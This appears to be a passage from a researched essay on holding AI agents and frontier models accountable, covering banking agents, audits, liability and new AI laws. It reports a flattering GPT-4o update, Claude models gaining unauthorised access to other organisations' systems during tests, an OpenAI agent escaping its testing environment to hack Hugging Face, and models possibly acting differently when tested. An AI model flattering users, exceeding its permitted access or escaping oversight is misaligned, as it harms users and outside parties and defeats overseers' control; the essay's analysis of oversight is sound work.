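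Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, an argument it called "a remarkable submission". The airline also pointed out that another page of its website gave the correct policy, but it couldn't explain why customers should trust one part of the site more than another. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded the customer C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

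The case is useful against a bank that blames its software, but it has limits. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The chatbot only gave wrong information, which the customer then acted on himself. He had also kept a screenshot of the conversation as evidence of what it had told him. A customer whose bank's agent moves her money without showing its steps may have no such evidence.

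Raymond Chan, head of enforcement at the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), said the banking regulator would never accept a bank's excuse that the machine had caused a problem with its controls, according to The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026). That makes the bank answerable to its regulator, but doesn't by itself get a customer's money back.

In 2026 the HKMA also published a *Discussion Paper on Agentic A.I. Governance in the Banking Sector*. It proposes that banks tell customers when they are dealing with an agent, offer human help and review, oversee agents meaningfully and keep records that let people trace what an agent did. The paper sets out preliminary views and creates no new obligations. *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI* (Lai, 2026) reports that banks have welcomed it, though smaller ones could find model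 governance difficult. American supervisors have excluded agents from SR 26-2, and the OCC's framework for examiners doesn't bind banks.

### One refused loan, two different disputes

A record of what an agent did can settle only some disputes. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, shows this in *Making agentic banking decisions contestable*, Contestability's response to the HKMA. In her invented example, Mei Lau earns HK$24,000 a month in salary and HK$6,000 from a continuing contract for services. The loan she wants requires HK$30,000 of eligible income, and the bank's agent refuses her.

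In one version, the agent has misclassified Mei's contract payments as transfers between her own accounts. The refusal notice identifies the excluded category, so she can explain what the payments are. A human reviewer checks her bank statements and contract, corrects the mistake and withdraws that reason for the refusal. He doesn't need to know how the model works to do this. The bank must still decide whether to lend.

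In the other version, the agent has made no mistake. The bank's rule excludes income from any contract that the client can end with less than 90 days' notice, and Mei's contract requires only 30. She accepts that the agent applied the rule correctly but asks why this income should count as zero. The reviewer knows the rule but not the reasons for it. Thornhill would have him ask whoever is responsible for the policy, and tell Mei that her objection remains open, rather than invent a justification.

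Otherwise, a bank could answer every complaint by showing that its agent followed the rules. Rejections under Earnest's rule against applicants without a green card would have passed that test. Thornhill hasn't tried her procedure at a bank or measured its cost. A bank can also admit that an objection is open and never answer it. A deadline for answering would help, as would publishing the number of open objections.

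### Which tools would have helped?

Several proposed tools can be judged by what they would have done about the $4,000 payment.

**Agent identification** would give the agent its own credential, linked to both the customer and the developer, so it wouldn't need her password. The bank could then see that an agent had sent the payment. If one developer's agent kept paying the wrong people, the bank could suspend it for all its customers. Identification would not have revealed that the agent had misread her instruction, and a malicious agent would still try to pass as a human. In November the HKMA launched Project SAGE to study topics including safeguards for agents' identity and authority, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong Launches Project SAGE to Study AI Agents in Finance* (2026).

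Narrow permissions would have done more. If the customer had let the agent pay only people she had paid before, the bank would have stopped the transfer to a new roofer. She should also be able to revoke the permission with one instruction to the bank, without changing her password. This limit would make the agent less convenient, since it couldn't book a roofer she hadn't paid before. Asking her to approve every payment would solve that problem in theory, but people who approve dozens of routine requests tend to stop reading them. Asking only about new payees and unusually large sums makes more sense, as does showing her the payee's name and the invoice together.

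**Spending limits** reduce the damage when other checks fail, provided that they cap total spending. With a limit of $500 per payment, an agent could still send $4,000 of a customer's money to the wrong roofer in eight instalments. A limit of $1,000 a week would cap her loss at $1,000 if she checked her account weekly. A 24-hour delay on payments to new payees would give her time to cancel a mistaken payment, though it would also delay some urgent ones.

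**Action logs** could show who was at fault, though they wouldn't have stopped the payment. A useful log would record her instruction in her own words, the documents the agent opened, the permission it used and the payment it sent, with the time of each step. The developer usually holds the first part of this record and the bank the last. They need a shared reference number to join the two, or they could repeat the failure at Apple and Goldman, where neither company compared its records with the other's. The log should not rely on the agent's explanation afterwards, because that explanation may be wrong.

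The developer also has a reason to lose or edit a log that shows its agent made the mistake. Sending the customer a copy of the log with each payment would make this harder. Even large banks, which have much more power than a customer to make demands of developers, worry about depending on them for information. In its response to an international consultation on AI in finance, JPMorgan Chase asked for minimum standards of control and transparency from companies that supply agents.

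### A default rule for the loss

None of these tools determines who pays when a mistake gets through. Under the current rule, the customer does, even though she can do little to make the agent read invoices more accurately. The developer can improve the agent, and the bank can enforce permissions and delay suspicious payments.

Developers can spread the cost of an agent's mistakes. Suppose a developer's agent makes a million payments, and one in 10,000 sends $4,000 to the wrong person. The total loss is $400,000, or 40 cents per payment. The developer could add that to its price or buy insurance, whereas a customer who lost $4,000 might be unable to pay her rent.

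Under one workable rule, the bank would quickly refund the customer, minus a small fixed amount. It would then recover the money from the developer if the agent's log showed that the agent had exceeded the customer's instructions, or if the developer couldn't produce a log. If the log showed that the customer had asked for the payment, she would bear the loss. The fixed amount would give her a reason to check what the agent was doing, and the log would make false claims harder.

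If banks had to refund every agent's mistakes, they would probably block all agents. They should therefore have to refund only the mistakes of agents that identify themselves and use limited permissions, which would also give customers a reason to stop sharing passwords. But a bank that chose which agents qualified could exclude those that move deposits to its competitors, so a regulator should set the conditions and let any agent that meets them connect.

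## Which of these tools still work for frontier models?

When an AI agent makes a mistaken payment, the error has an amount and a date, and a customer usually notices it. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, can also fail the way a social media feed does, a little at a time and across millions of people who never receive a decision. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model with such a fault in April 2025.

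### The update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version agreed with users too readily, a fault researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The sycophancy probably came from training. OpenAI has a model write replies to a prompt, rates them with a set of reward signals, and adjusts the model to make highly rated replies more likely. For this update, staff added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

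Suppose a user asks whether to put his savings into a friend's business. One possible reply warns him of the risks, and another praises his courage. With invented scores, the weight on approval decides which reply training favours:

| Reply | Main signal | User approval | Total if approval counts for 20% | Total if approval counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
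| Flattering | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Facebook's ranking formula had a similar flaw, because its staff also gave weight to an ambiguous reaction. But a feed selects from posts that other people wrote, whereas training changes what the model itself writes, even for users who never touch the buttons. A thumbs-up is also a more direct sign of approval than an angry comment, so asking people what they like, as some researchers suggest for feeds, would not have prevented this failure.

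OpenAI corrected its mistake much faster than Facebook, which took three years to stop rewarding angry reactions. Users could see the flattery in a single reply, while a feed's readers can't see what the ranking left out. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's staff had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. Still, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and restoring the old model did not retract any advice the new one had given.

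### Reviewers without a veto

Human review works best when the task is fixed and a person can judge the result in the time available. OpenAI's expert testers worked under roughly those conditions and came close to catching a model's sycophancy. Before the launch, some of them reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy, looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, so OpenAI released it. The testers did not have the authority to stop the launch. OpenAI later admitted that it had made the wrong call and committed to blocking launches over such warnings even when the metrics look good.

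People can review releases this way because there are few of them, but they can't review everything a frontier model produces, as Anthropic found when it searched for misconduct by its Claude models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions during cybersecurity tests when Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

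Anthropic found three of the incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some relevant transcripts, and staff discovered the fourth incident only in August 2026, while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, which would take a person about 8 million hours to read at one minute each. It used software for a first pass and had Claude examine the 9.2 million transcripts the software flagged. Anthropic found no further incidents of similar severity.

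Random sampling works well for finding common errors in refusals or removals, but it would have been little help in finding these four incidents. If each incident occupied one transcript, a random sample of a million transcripts would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them. Developers therefore have to let software choose which transcripts people read, and someone who reads only those can't discover what the software missed.

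Review becomes practical again when a deployer gives the model a narrow task. For example, a bank employee can check the income a frontier model extracted from a payslip against the payslip, even if the model can do many other things.

### What METR could confirm

An audit is useful only if the system changes little after testing and the tests resemble its real use. Frontier models meet neither condition well. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that accurate findings can become misleading within days or weeks. People also use these models for almost anything, so 3,000 tests without a failure rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000 only for tasks like those tested. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, a limitation that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges.

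That report, published in August, argues that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. The argument depends on Anthropic's claims that the models probably lack strong abilities they could use covertly, that it would probably have noticed severe and pervasive misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

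Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check its reasoning but not whether its account of the models was complete. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

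Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither. But the public version of Anthropic's own report omitted examples that led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader could have been too reassured by it.

Similarly, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's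 early-warning threshold.

Outside reviewers now see more, but the public has gained less. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR was still free to disclose that the redactions existed and to describe the ones that mattered.

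### Is an embedded evaluator like a bank supervisor?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them.

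It is true that METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor, whose access a bank can't end because it dislikes a finding. But METR has still acted independently. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public version. An evaluator can be useful without the power to stop anything, as long as people don't treat its involvement as regulation.

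A bigger difficulty is the lack of a standard. New York's auditors could at least calculate an impact ratio, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, so Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" is premature. Developers report results on alignment benchmarks, but their training may simply have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra wants the underlying evidence to be public so that other researchers can argue about it and develop standards. Anthropic's redactions are hard to reconcile with this proposal, though a company could publish more about its monitoring failures than about its research methods.

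Brundage, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and his colleagues propose grading audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1, which they consider the best of current practice, would be the baseline for frontier AI. At Level 2, their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors would see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. At Level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at Level 3 or 4.

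The grades would keep a company from presenting a light review of its own paperwork as a full inspection. Brundage and colleagues also propose that audit findings expire when their assumptions stop holding, and that a new body oversee the auditors, like the one Congress set up after Enron. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI companies, so they stand to benefit if governments require audits. But the proposal also includes limits on auditors, such as public disclosure of financial ties and a search for ways to make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

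### Appeals without a decision

A person can appeal only a decision that somebody can identify and reverse. Frontier models sometimes produce one, as when a bank uses a model to refuse a loan, and the usual rights then apply. GPT-4o's flattery involved no such decision, and a user who acted on its bad advice might still think the advice was good.

People outside the conversation have even less to appeal against. The organisations whose systems Claude entered had not asked it to do anything. Anthropic notified them, but in one case it did not discover the intrusion until about seven months afterwards, and no reviewer could undo the access.

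The closest equivalent to a successful appeal is a rollback, in which the developer replaces a faulty model for everyone at once. This works only if the developer controls every copy, so it can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. Outsiders can ask for a rollback but usually can't require one. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for firms that build on other companies' models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Complaints may help the office find a fault, but they don't by themselves get anyone a remedy.

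### What the new laws let outsiders see and stop

Governments have begun to write rules for frontier models specifically, with very different powers:

| Law or policy | What outsiders can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The public sees safety frameworks and a report on each new model. The state also receives incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use. | Nothing in advance. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. |
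| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same, with incident reports due within 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days | Nothing in advance. Fines rise to $3 million for repeated violations. |
| The EU's AI Act | The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate models. | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. |
| The US access framework of June 2026 | The federal government can examine a model before release. | Nothing on paper, but the government has delayed releases in practice. |

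The main duties in California's law apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the largest fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The law also protects whistleblowers, who may matter more than the fines because they can reveal what a published framework omits. But it focuses on catastrophes, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Its reporting rules would almost certainly not cover GPT-4o's flattery, and they might not cover a break-in that injured nobody.

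New York's RAISE Act creates an office for frontier AI in the Department of Financial Services, the agency that investigated the Apple Card. Congress could still override both states' laws. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that a draft federal bill Anthropic shared with Congress would have replaced so much state law that passing it might have been no better than passing nothing.

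The EU has gone furthest in law. It has postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models already apply. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

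The Commission's first test concerns the Claude incidents and a separate incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Lawyers dispute the Commission's jurisdiction because the AI Act exempts research, which they say includes testing. If they are right, the strongest of these laws doesn't cover testing, the stage at which both companies' agents did their damage.

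The US government has used more power with fewer published rules. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 created a "voluntary" system in which developers give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. Within days, the government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban "chaotic". According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), Anthropic had to withdraw the model and restored it on 1 July. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI was also under government pressure and first released GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

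The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the system a licensing regime in all but name. The administration reportedly finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A government may have good reason to keep the details of its cybersecurity tests secret, since developers could train models to pass them, but that doesn't justify hiding who makes the decision, what standard applies and how a company can challenge the decision. Under Bovens's definition, this system makes developers accountable to the government, but it is hard to see who holds the government accountable.

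### Harm larger than the firm

Liability depends on a defendant who can pay and a claimant who can prove causation. Causation can be easy to prove when an agent hacks a company, because the developer's transcripts may show exactly what it did. It is much harder to prove that months of flattering conversation led someone to leave a job, or that a criminal could not have made a weapon without a model's help.

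Strict liability would spare claimants from proving carelessness, which makes sense when outsiders can't judge how a developer trained its model. Claimants would still have to prove causation, and they could still go uncompensated if the developer didn't have enough money to pay the damages.

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm this year, and could eliminate the risk for $400 million. The precaution is worth buying because the expected harm is $1 billion. But the developer can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $200 million, and it saves money by skipping the precaution. Multiplying the damages can correct for a low chance of having to pay, but it doesn't help here because the developer has no more money to pay them.

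Compulsory insurance could change the developer's incentives. If the developer had to insure the whole $100 billion and the insurer charged the expected loss, the premium would be $1 billion without the precaution and nothing with it, so the developer would buy the precaution. In practice, insurers have no record of past catastrophes to estimate their probability from, and some have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests quickly and to buy only from frontier developers that carry explicit cover.

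The insurance system for American nuclear power is a partial model for frontier AI. Each operator must buy private insurance, and after a serious accident the others must contribute to a shared fund, which raises the total available to roughly $16 billion. This gives every operator a reason to worry about the others' safety. But Congress capped the industry's liability, so the public carries the risk of any damage above the cap. A fund for frontier AI would have far fewer companies to draw on.

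Prior approval, in which a regulator must permit a model before anyone uses it, doesn't depend on the developer's assets or on proof after a disaster. But the regulator must be able to recognise a dangerous model, and Cotra's objection applies to officials as much as to auditors. A mistaken refusal also deprives people of a useful model, and established companies may find the process easier than new ones. These drawbacks are easier to accept for a narrow class of models that could cause irreversible harm than for every new release.

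### Better access or earlier intervention

Supporters of the existing tools can argue that the tools have worked when somebody had enough information. OpenAI reversed its update within days. The prospect of sharing transcripts with METR led Anthropic to find an incident its own search had missed, and METR could see from private figures how close the research speed-up was to twofold. On this view, lawmakers mainly need to give outsiders a right to the access that Anthropic now grants voluntarily.

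People who think these tools act too late can cite some of the same cases. Anthropic found its fourth incident about seven months after it happened, and METR published its reviews of the mid-July models in late October and early November. The conclusion that risk was low rested mainly on what the models could not yet do, and this reasoning becomes less reliable as models become more capable. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition makes every frontier company underinvest in safety, because falling behind is too damaging. If so, a company that learns of a danger from an auditor may still go ahead.

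Better access is probably enough for faults like GPT-4o's flattery, which people can notice and a developer can reverse. But the first clear evidence of some other faults could be a catastrophe, so somebody outside the company needs the power to delay models that might cause one, under published criteria, for a limited time and subject to challenge in court. That power would have to cover testing and internal use as well as release, because the OpenAI and Anthropic agents broke into other organisations' systems while still being tested by their developers.
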